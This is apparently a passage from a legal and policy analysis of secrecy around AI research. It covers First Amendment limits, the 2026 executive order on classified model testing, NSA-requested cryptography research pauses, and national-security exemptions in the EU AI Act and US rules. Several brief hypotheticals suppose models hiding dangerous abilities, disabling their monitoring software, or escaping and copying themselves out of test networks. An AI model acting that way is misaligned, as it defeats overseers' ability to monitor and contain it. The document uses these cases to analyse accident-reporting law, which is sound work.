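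Researchers who publish source code so that others can check a paper's results have a good argument under all these decisions. The argument for weights is weaker, but safety researchers do examine weights to find out how a model works, and the Third Circuit's test depends on how the material is used. Rozenshtein also accepts that a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all.

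Congress could probably restrict the release of dangerous weights, but a ban on describing how to train them would face much stronger objections. A law could also forbid a company to train a model above a certain size while leaving it free to publish the training method.

### What Congress could write into a new law

The major questions doctrine would not block a law that expressly gave an agency power to classify private AI research. But Mark and Scher expect courts to treat enforcement of such a law as a classic prior restraint. In their view, classification alone would not justify the restraint, because the Pentagon Papers were already classified when the government sued, unsuccessfully, to stop newspapers from publishing them.

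Most researchers would obey a classification label backed by criminal penalties without waiting for an injunction. The Ninth Circuit panel cited evidence that people in the encryption field were already censoring themselves to avoid upsetting the officials who decided on their licenses. It also held that a person can challenge this kind of licensing system without first applying for a license.

Congress could improve the law's chances in court by adding the safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case on film censorship. A reviewer would have to decide within a short, fixed time, and the government would have to go to court and prove its case, with the court ruling quickly. These safeguards would fix the delays that helped to defeat the encryption rules, but the government would still need a good enough reason to suppress a particular paper.

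The law would also need a precise definition of what it covered. New Jersey's gun-file law survived a vagueness challenge in the Third Circuit because it covered only digital instructions that could program a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts. A court can test whether a file does that. A ban on publishing "any improvement to frontier training methods" would be much harder to apply, since nobody may know for years whether a statistics paper contains one.

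Officials could keep the definition current by regulation, but the ordinary process is slow. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a major proposal can take up to 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60, and a final review can take up to 90 more. An existing exception for military matters might shorten this, and Mark and Scher want Congress to grant further exemptions. Faster rules would keep pace with the research, but a scientist could start a project lawfully and find its results banned before publication.

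### The same discovery inside and outside a state-run project

Suppose an engineer at a private company discovers that a common training technique makes models hide dangerous abilities. The company can publish the finding unless a statute covers the finding and the government persuades a judge that the danger justifies an exception to the rule against prior restraints. The First Amendment does not stop the company from firing the engineer for publishing without permission.

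The project engineer has probably signed a review agreement, and officials can classify the finding because the project produced it for the government. An engineer who published anyway could lose their clearance, job and any earnings from the publication, and might face prosecution. *Snepp* leaves little room for a free-speech defense to a breach of the agreement. If the engineer leaked the finding to a newspaper, the Pentagon Papers decision would help the editors resist an injunction but would not excuse the engineer.

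A national project could therefore silence much of the field without any new secrecy law. If the leading AI companies joined it as a consortium, many of the people who best understood frontier models would have signed these agreements. The Constitution would still protect independent researchers' right to publish, but they would know less about the project's accidents.

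## Classified testing and requested research pauses at private AI companies

The First Amendment restricts what the government can order private researchers to keep secret, but a company may still keep a secret because officials asked. In 2026 the leading American AI companies agreed to let the government test their models under a framework that the public cannot read. According to news reports, three of them also paused research on cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption, at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). Congress had passed no law classifying AI research, and none of the reports mentions a court order.

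### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a secret procedure for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company isn't guaranteed to see the results for its own model.

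The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for companies. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". Officials and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. Because the order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, officials could receive a model well over a month before the public does. Semafor's description of the arrangement, as a request to submit models 30 days before release, leaves out this distinction.

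Under another clause, nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models, so officials cannot cite this part as legal authority for blocking a release. The clause doesn't forbid them from asking a company to delay a release or from relying on another law to block one.

Only the government's testing is classified in this system. Officials can classify the NSA's tests and results under the ordinary rules because the agency produces them, but that does not make a privately developed model secret. A company could publish its own engineers' finding that a model can disable the software monitoring it. But if NSA testers found this first, officials could classify their report, and company staff without clearances might never learn the details. If the model broke out of the NSA's test network, the order would not require the agency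 to tell the public.

The government had arranged to test private models before the order. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The order's main change was to have an intelligence agency lead the testing. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the secret criteria, and that the public will not be able to comment on those criteria, though it usually can when the federal government sets standards. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the government may never release the benchmarks. Three days after the order, Trump issued a separate memorandum on AI in the national security agencies.

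### A framework that only participants can read

On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day officials went over the framework with the companies. According to three unnamed sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the administration did not plan to publish it and would give the details only to participants. The AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

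The order classifies the benchmarking process but has no provision for classifying the framework. The administration seems to have chosen to withhold the framework, and parts of it leaked immediately. People briefed on the meetings told Axios, for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), that the framework applied only to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A day later, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that the administration might add open models, which anyone can download.

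Some criticism concerned fairness to companies. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that a company left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. Ropes & Gray expects that declining could become difficult, because a voluntary framework that most of an industry accepts tends to turn into a standard that everyone must meet.

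Other critics objected to secret rules in principle. One of Mitchell's interviewees called final agency decisions of this kind "textbook public records". That is too confident, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts classified information and confidential business information, among others, though those exemptions would not obviously cover the whole framework. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told Mitchell that the government could be transparent while protecting national security.

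A Semafor columnist thought critics had misunderstood the framework's purpose. The columnist accepted that nobody approves drugs or tests car safety by secret methods, but argued that nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe and that the reviews mainly give the government early knowledge of what is coming. The government would want to keep that knowledge private anyway, the columnist reasoned, because it could help with cyberattacks and defenses.

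There is good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer who saw them could train a model to pass and an adversary could learn what the NSA fears most. There is less reason to hide which models the framework covers or what companies promise when they join. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the benchmarks classified while publishing a rough screen, based on computing power or capabilities, so that developers know whether they are under review. Outsiders can't tell from leaks whether the framework requires companies to report accidents to the government, or to keep quiet about accidents during testing.

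### The cryptography pauses

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios, reports that the government's private talks with AI companies about encryption began in the summer of 2026. At least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help defeat encryption. The companies had not defeated encryption, but the administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

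Reuters gave the most detailed account of the pauses in a December 6 story, which Geo News republished as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of its two unnamed sources said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. Both said Google's cryptography research had effectively stopped in November.

In October, the public knew that AI might threaten encryption but did not know that the government was already intervening. That month, OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that leading cryptographers were worried about what might come next.

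On October 4, Trump chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The task force coordinates federal AI policy and reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. A week earlier, AI executives had signed a voluntary accord under which their companies would largely police themselves. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI "almost certainly" influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency, though Trump did not give that reason in his announcement.

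The first public sign of a pause came on November 30, when The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of that story, *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'*, Chen also wanted any such work kept "need-to-know". OpenAI, a private company, was applying the government's rule for classified documents to research that no official was known to have classified.

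*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusion that followed. Also on November 30, Anthropic announced a theoretical result about newer encryption standards, so its reported pause did not stop all of its publishing in the field. On December 2 the NSA urged organizations to upgrade their encryption immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight large technology companies supported the call. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, rumors spread about what the models had achieved, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

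On December 3 the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

OpenAI and Anthropic responded on December 5 with a joint statement (Anthropic 2026). The companies said that in recent months, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the government, consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", and restricted access to the findings, and that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Clayton issued a statement the same day calling cooperation between the companies and the government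 essential.

Reuters then reported that the NSA was considering much broader restrictions. People in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Companies might have to show the agency significant code-breaking findings first, and to stop customers from using commercial models to find weaknesses in encryption. The NSA had shared these proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not determine whether the agency intended them as formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

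On December 8 the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". The agency said it was working with the companies to protect their technology and staff from foreign spies, according to *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), another Reuters story, carried by The Straits Times.

### What the companies and the government have confirmed

Companies and officials have confirmed that researchers found weaknesses, that the companies reported them to the government, and that the two sides discussed what to tell the public. Neither the joint statement nor the passages Reuters quoted from the NSA's statement confirm that the agency asked anyone to pause. The NSA rejected the description of its work as slowing down technology, but that is not a denial that it asked for a pause.

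The pauses probably happened. The *New York Times*, Reuters and Axios reported that the government had asked for them, and The Information reportedly saw Chen's message to OpenAI's staff. Details such as the month Anthropic stopped come from one or two anonymous people, and VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. The evidence for the proposed rules is weaker because it comes from Reuters' two sources.

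There is even less evidence for VandeHei's report that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei names no source or model and doesn't explain what a rejection involved. Officials may have advised a company to delay a release and the company may have agreed, or officials may have threatened consequences. A threat would be hard to reconcile with the order's statement that it creates no licensing requirement. VandeHei's comparison of the reviews to "a secret regulatory regime" is an exaggeration if companies can refuse without penalty.

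On the evidence so far, the government also did not take over the companies' cryptography research. A successful request to pause one line of research falls far short of Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test for a government-led project.

### The argument over restricting cryptography research

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. A two-month pause in cryptography research could use up most of a company's lead in that field, though not its lead in every other field.

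Delay could also hurt the people trying to protect computer systems. The joint statement says that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their systems by mid-2027 to newer encryption standards, which are not affected by the weaknesses they found. But if those standards had some other flaw, a pause might prevent American researchers from finding it until much of the internet depended on the standards. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that major companies and independent experts think research controls would harm national security.

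A clearance requirement would exclude many of the people best able to do the work. American AI companies employ foreign experts around the world, and would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve important research for Americans. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could be barred from seeing their own work after the government classified it. Clearances would also make secrecy easier to enforce, because private-sector mathematicians would have to sign nondisclosure agreements to get them.

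The first-look proposal would partly close the gap in the Invention Secrecy Act that the NSA's director described in 1979. The agency would learn of an AI company's findings even if the company never applied for a patent, but would still need legal power or the company's agreement to prevent publication.

*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) gives historical reasons to distrust the government in this role. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would hold the keys. Matt Blaze, an outside computer scientist, found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually dropped the plan. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the NSA had secretly influenced a federal encryption standard to weaken it. Neither case is a close precedent for a research pause, because the government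 was trying to preserve its access to communications, not to delay research. But both show why a first look is risky, since the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them and might prefer to exploit a new weakness before anyone repairs it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role on a podcast broadcast on December 6. He called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work and "who sees what when". Executives rarely welcome government control over research, though OpenAI has good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the NSA. Altman described encryption as a special case because the government has a strong interest in it, so his argument would not automatically extend to, say, a finding that a common training method makes models deceptive.

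Temporary secrecy also has practical benefits. If a company published a method for breaking encryption before banks and hospitals had upgraded, criminals could use it against them. Keeping the details within a small team makes them harder to steal, and the need for secrecy declines as organizations replace the vulnerable systems. This supports withholding a particular method for a limited time, but it is a much weaker reason to hide a government request for a pause, because knowing about the request would not help anyone break encryption.

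### How long the public did not know

The government announced Executive Order 14409 when Trump signed it, and the outline of the testing framework leaked on the day officials briefed the companies. The cryptography arrangements stayed secret for longer. If Anthropic stopped work in October, one to two months passed before the *New York Times* reported the NSA's request. Google's pause stayed secret for about five weeks at most. The talks with the government began in the summer, so they probably stayed secret for at least two months and perhaps for five.

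This happened without a statute, at companies where most staff had no legal duty to the government to keep it secret. OpenAI had to tell its researchers what to stop working on, after which many people could tell a reporter. The government also needed the public's help, because it could not get organizations to replace their encryption without telling them there was some urgency.

An AI accident might create neither kind of pressure. Suppose a model escaped from a test network during a classified evaluation and engineers shut it down within an hour. Officials would not need the public to do anything, and perhaps only a few dozen people would know. If those people had clearances, they could go to prison for revealing certain details. The small cryptography team that the NSA reportedly wanted would similarly have made leaks less likely.

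A delay of a few months is therefore a poor guide to how long other arrangements last, because outsiders can count only the ones that came to light. VandeHei's report gives no dates for the models that the administration supposedly rejected, so outsiders cannot tell how long those decisions stayed hidden. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged the cryptographic weaknesses but are withholding the dates of discovery, so the public cannot calculate how long the government knew about them before it issued a warning.

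## The EU AI Act's exclusion of military, defense and national-security AI

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets safety rules for high-risk ones such as policing and hiring. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess the models' risks and report serious incidents. Article 2(3) exempts AI for military, defense and national-security purposes from all these rules, so a state-run AI project in the EU might not need secrecy laws to keep an accident private.

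The Act mainly binds providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. A provider can also put a system into service, which means supplying it for first use, including the provider's own use. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Government bodies can be either, so without the exemption a defense ministry could have the same duties as a company.

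### The three parts of Article 2(3)

Holistic AI's *Article 2* reproduces the current wording of the exclusion. Under the first subparagraph of Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law or affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of body a state entrusts with the work. This mostly repeats a limit in the EU's founding treaties. It protects only EU member states, so the US government could not invoke it for its own project.

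The second subparagraph contains the main exemption, which covers an AI system "in so far" as someone supplies or uses it exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. The words "in so far" allow the Act to apply to one use of a system and not another. If an army and a hospital use the same image-recognition system, only the army's use is exempt.

The third subparagraph covers AI systems that have not been placed on the market or put into service in the EU. The Act can normally apply to a foreign provider if its system's output is used in the EU, but this subparagraph exempts the system if that use is exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. An American intelligence agency could therefore send the Polish army an AI-written threat assessment without bringing its system under the Act.

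Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but left the exemption in Article 2(3) unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the paragraphs of Article 2 on product-safety and data-protection law, and added one on overlapping requirements. It also postponed the main rules for high-risk uses, such as policing, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Until then, the exemption matters less for those uses, because civilian systems don't have to meet the postponed rules either.

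### Why the purpose decides

The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work, so a private company that builds targeting software for an army can rely on it just as the army can. But a defense ministry cannot rely on it for everything it does. A military hospital's use of AI to diagnose civilian patients, for example, probably comes under the Act.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's binding articles, a military system comes under the Act if someone uses it for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily. A provider that markets one system for both military and civilian purposes must make it comply, but an army's use of it is still exempt. An army's use of a system sold for civilian purposes is also exempt, even if nobody has modified the system.

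The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exemption more loosely, as covering systems "exclusively designed" for military, defense or national-security purposes. That is misleading because the exemption depends on how a system is used. An office chatbot becomes exempt when soldiers use it to plan an attack, and a surveillance system designed for soldiers loses its exemption when the police use it to watch a protest.

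### Whether the exemption covers general-purpose models

The second and third subparagraphs exempt "AI systems", which the Act distinguishes from models. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and developers build it into systems by adding software, interfaces and permission to act. The Act's separate exclusions for research cover "AI systems or AI models", so lawmakers could have named models in these subparagraphs too.

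Read literally, the Act could therefore apply to a company that supplied a frontier model only to defense ministries, even if every system built on the model was exempt. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the Act would presume that the model posed "systemic risk", and the company would have the heaviest duties.

Two good arguments count against this reading. First, the Act applies to a model only once a provider places it on the EU market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A ministry that trains a model for its own use has arguably not done that, though a contractor that sells one to the ministry probably has. Second, the first subparagraph is not limited to systems. If the contractor had to give the Commission details of a model built for a member state's intelligence service, the state could reasonably object that the Act was affecting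 its powers over national security.

Recital 97 complicates the first argument. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points out that under this recital, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. A defense contractor could therefore bring its model under the Act by putting its exempt military system into service. However, the recital adds that the duties for models then apply "in addition to those for AI systems", which makes little sense when no duties apply to the system. Pistillo also cites Court of Justice rulings that a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot override it.

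A model built solely for a member state's armed forces is probably exempt, but the Act's text leaves room for doubt. The European Commission acknowledges in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act clearly covers a frontier model sold to the general public, even if some customers are armies.

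### Research and development before release

Two other exclusions could keep a state laboratory's model outside the Act even if the project had no military purpose. The broader one, Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development before a provider places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. Suppose a civilian research ministry trained a frontier model to help European industry, and the model copied itself out of its test environment before the ministry had put it into service. Article 2(8) would normally exempt the ministry's work on the model. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the ministry could not rely on it if engineers were testing the model on a working power grid.

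The other exclusion, Article 2(6), can still apply after a model enters service. It covers systems and models whose "sole purpose" is scientific research and development, both when developers build them and when they enter service. According to Recital 25, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these exclusions are meant to support innovation and respect scientific freedom.

It is hard to tell when a laboratory has stopped developing a model and started using it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and a state laboratory might never release its best model. Pistillo, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that a provider can put a system into service by giving its own staff in the EU access to it. On that view, a civilian laboratory would lose the protection of Article 2(8) once its engineers began using the model to write their code, even if nobody outside the laboratory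 could use it.

Pistillo thinks the scientific research exemption in Article 2(6) is too narrow to cover the laboratory, even if its engineers were using the model for research, because the model must have been built specifically for science and serve no other purpose. The Act doesn't define scientific research, but it treats product-oriented research separately. To distinguish the two, Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, Article 2(6) might cover a small model that researchers trained to study deception, but not one that engineers used to build more capable successors.

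The comparison with chemicals is helpful but far from decisive, because AI research has no equivalent of the one-tonne limit. Pistillo notes that other scholars have looked instead to EU data-protection law, where scientific research is interpreted broadly to include technological development and privately funded work. A court that followed that approach might exempt much more of an AI laboratory's work.

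A defense laboratory would rarely need to join this argument, because Article 2(8) would exempt its model during development and Article 2(3) would exempt it once the armed forces began using it.

### Four cases

Suppose the French defense ministry trains its own model to plan military operations, and the model escapes from a test network and damages a hospital's computers. The ministry would have no duties under the Act, because the model was still in testing and its only purpose was military. The harm to civilians would not change this, because the exemption depends on what people use a system for, not on whom it harms.

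A second possibility is that a company sells a general-purpose model throughout the EU and adapts a version for the German army. This arrangement may be the most common. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) cites research suggesting that useful AI typically starts with commercial providers and later reaches the military. The army's use would be exempt, but the company would still have its duties for the commercial model. If soldiers discovered that their version could switch off its monitoring software, the version used by banks and schools might have the same flaw, and if it did, the company could not ignore it.

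A company that supplies both civilian and military customers could sell the army the same compliant system it sells to everyone else. It would need a separate version only if the army wanted something the Act forbids or makes too costly. Vogiatzoglou overstates the problem, then, in thinking that such suppliers will have to develop at least two types of system, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't.

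In the third case, an army lends the police a system it built to track enemy fighters, and the police use it to identify people at a riot. The system would then come under the Act, and the police would have to make sure it complied. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, expect such a system to count as high-risk and ask what guarantees that anyone will follow the rules. If the army had classified the system's design, the police might be unable to document how it worked.

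The Act's bans on certain practices, including most live facial recognition by police in public places, already apply. The main rules for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. Even then, the public might learn little about police systems, because they go into a part of the EU's database that only supervisory authorities can see.

Suppose the US government builds a model in Nevada and never releases it in Europe. The Act doesn't apply if nobody in the EU uses the model or its output. Under the third subparagraph, it also wouldn't apply if the project shared the output with a European army for military purposes. But if the project sent a European health agency a plan for distributing vaccines, the Act could apply to the system that produced it. The Act's exemption for foreign public authorities covers only cooperation with European police and courts. Enforcing EU rules against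 the US government would still be very difficult.

If the American model escaped and copied itself to a server in Frankfurt, the Act would be hard to apply, because it places duties on people who supply or use AI, and nobody would have supplied the escaped copy. A German company that found and used the copy could become a deployer, but the US government would not obviously become a provider in the EU.

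### The treaty and the Court of Justice

Recital 24 of the AI Act bases the whole exemption on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. For military and defense AI, the recital gives two further reasons: the treaty has separate rules for the EU's common defense policy, and international law is better suited to regulating lethal force.

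The Court of Justice has rejected the argument that a state can escape EU law simply by invoking national security. It ruled on two sets of cases on October 6, 2020. *Privacy International* concerned British powers to make telecommunications companies hand over bulk data to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian rules that made such companies store data about their customers' communications. The governments argued that these measures were outside EU law because they protected national security. The Court disagreed, because the measures imposed duties on companies in a field that EU law already regulated. It treated the state's own security activities as outside EU law only if they imposed no such duties.

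Vogiatzoglou describes what followed as a long struggle between the governments and the Court. In 2021 the member states tried to add a broad exemption covering both public and private bodies to a proposed law on the privacy of electronic communications. Almost the same wording ended up in the AI Act. According to European Sources Online, the Council, where the national governments sit, agreed its position on the Act in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed in June 2023. The two sides reached a deal on December 9, 2023. Vogiatzoglou writes that they settled Article 2(3) in the final stages of those talks.

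Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) may conflict with the 2020 rulings, because it exempts companies as well as governments, and that the rulings should prevail. This goes further than the rulings do. They prevent a national government from citing security to avoid an existing EU law, but they do not require the EU to regulate every subject it could. When EU lawmakers exempt a military contractor from a new law, they do not release it from any existing duty under that law.

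Constantino and van der Linden conclude more modestly that the treaty did not require the AI Act to exempt national security. This is more persuasive, at least where companies do the work. It means the EU's lawmakers chose much of the exemption and could narrow it, though a law directly regulating a state's own intelligence officers would be much harder to defend.

The rulings also limit what governments can call national security, a term the Act does not define. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court described it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for instance against terrorism. A threat to national security must be more serious and specific than the general risk of crime or disorder, which is a matter of public security. A government that labeled ordinary border checks as national security to avoid the Act would therefore risk losing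 in court.

The distinction is harder to apply to AI than to a single police operation. A provider must decide whether its system is exempt before selling it, when nobody knows which threats the system will face. Vogiatzoglou also notes that intelligence agencies increasingly work with the police, so the same system may serve both. If it does, it is no longer exclusively for national security, and the police use comes under the Act. The Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, favor a narrow reading of the exemption, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

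Other EU laws may still apply to an exempt AI system. If an intelligence agency trains a model on phone records that a telecommunications company collected, data-protection law can apply because of the company's involvement. That might help the people whose records the agency used, but it would not require anyone to report that the model had evaded its controls unless the failure also exposed personal data.

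### The critics and the governments' reply

Civil-society groups, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the European Disability Forum, campaigned against the exemption because they feared that governments would stretch it to cover matters such as border management. Critics can point to several governments that recently stretched the term "national security" to resist scrutiny of Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone.

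Constantino and van der Linden add that secrecy can prevent anyone from properly testing the AI that security services use. They imagine an intelligence agency whose AI searches public sources and flags the wrong person. The agency obtains a warrant, then surveils and profiles the person, and prosecutors may eventually charge an innocent person. The AI Act would require a civilian authority using a comparable high-risk system to check its accuracy and keep a human in charge. The intelligence agency has no such duty under the Act, so any protection has to come from national law.

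The governments answer that national and international law already cover this work, and that security agencies have special operational needs. Constantino and van der Linden find some support for this in a 2017 Dutch law that requires the intelligence services to use accurate data and trustworthy models, much as the AI Act requires of high-risk systems. They accept that further EU rules might be unnecessary for a country with such a law, but not for one whose agencies have a questionable record.

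The appeal to international law is weaker for accidents. The Geneva Conventions and related treaties govern how armies fight and how they treat prisoners and civilians. Most of these rules would probably not apply to a model that escaped from a laboratory in peacetime. Constantino and van der Linden also observe that enforcement, when it happens at all, usually comes years later.

Secrecy alone does not justify a complete exemption, because the Act already handles secrecy for police systems by putting them in a closed register instead of exempting them. Lawmakers could have required defense laboratories to report accidents to a similarly restricted group of national officials. The governments' best objection is to the power this would give the EU. Once the EU decides what a defense ministry must report, its courts can decide whether the ministry has reported enough, and many member states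 would see that as interference with their national security.

A member state can still create such a duty under its own law, since Article 2(3) limits only the Act's reach. But an escaped model can cross borders, and a neighboring country would then depend on whatever reporting rules the first state had adopted.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the EU, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in 2024. The treaty sets general principles that countries that join it must put into effect. It does not cover national defense at all. Countries also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human-rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

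A December 2023 draft of the convention would have exempted only the protection of "essential" national security interests. Constantino and van der Linden preferred that approach to the AI Act's, though they expected arguments over what counted as essential. The final text dropped the word "essential". The convention also excludes research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might cover a state laboratory that tested a surveillance model on real people, but it would not cover most accidents inside a closed test network.

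The condition about human rights mostly repeats duties that countries already have. Vogiatzoglou notes that the European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security, so a European government can be liable if its security services violate someone's rights by using AI. To hold the government liable, that person would first have to find out that AI was involved.

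## National-security exclusions in US federal AI rules

The EU AI Act's exemption depends on how an AI system is used, while US rules for the government's own AI depend mainly on whether the AI is part of a national security system, a legal category of government information systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work. For national security systems, agencies follow presidential memoranda and military directives, some of which are partly secret. They follow public instructions from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for other AI.

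### The definition

The category comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, a law on protecting government computers. According to the text reproduced by NIST, the federal standards institute, the system must be used or operated by an agency, or by a contractor or other organization on its behalf, and must meet at least one of six tests.

1. It involves intelligence activities.
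2. It involves making or breaking codes for national security.
3. It involves the command and control of military forces.
4. It involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon.
5. It is critical to directly carrying out a military or intelligence mission.
6. It is under procedures for protecting classified information at all times.

Routine business systems, such as those for payroll and logistics, do not qualify as national security systems under the fifth test. The statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, applies this exception only to that test. PolicyRisk's *Title 44, §3552* summarizes the sixth test separately, as covering systems "always kept classified". A payroll system that an agency always handled as classified would therefore still be a national security system.

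The definition doesn't mention AI or depend on how dangerous a system is. A model falls into the category because of the system it runs in, so a contractor's computers can qualify just as the Navy's can.

The sixth test matters most for a civilian project. Suppose the Energy Department sponsored a consortium to train a frontier model for scientific research, with no military mission. The training network would still be a national security system if officials kept all of it under procedures for classified information at all times. That one security decision could bar staff from discussing an accident and also exempt the model from the civilian AI rules. A network that held classified files only occasionally would not meet this test.

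### What the budget office's rules leave out

OMB's current rules date from April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, covers using AI, and a companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers buying it. The White House (2025) announced that the two would remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". M-25-21 was still the standard in June 2026, when the president told officials in a memorandum to use it as a model.

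M-25-21's strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before they deploy it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, and keep a human in charge. If an agency can't meet these requirements, it must stop using the AI or get a waiver from its chief AI officer. None of the required practices obliges an agency to tell the public about an accident. Outsiders would benefit mainly because the agency had to look for problems and put its assessment in writing.

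Vought excluded any AI used as part of a national security system. As in the EU, the exclusion depends on how the AI is used, so the rules cover a commercial model when it helps decide veterans' benefits but not when it is used in a military command center.

Intelligence agencies have a second exemption. OMB encourages them to follow the practices for high-impact AI but doesn't require it, even when the AI is outside any national security system. The Defense Department has no such exemption for AI outside those systems, such as a tool that helps diagnose patients in a military hospital.

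| Requirement | AI in a national security system | Other Defense Department AI | Other AI at intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices for high-impact AI | Excluded | Covered | Excluded |
| Reporting and publishing waivers of those practices | Excluded | Covered | Excluded |
| Annual inventory of AI uses | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

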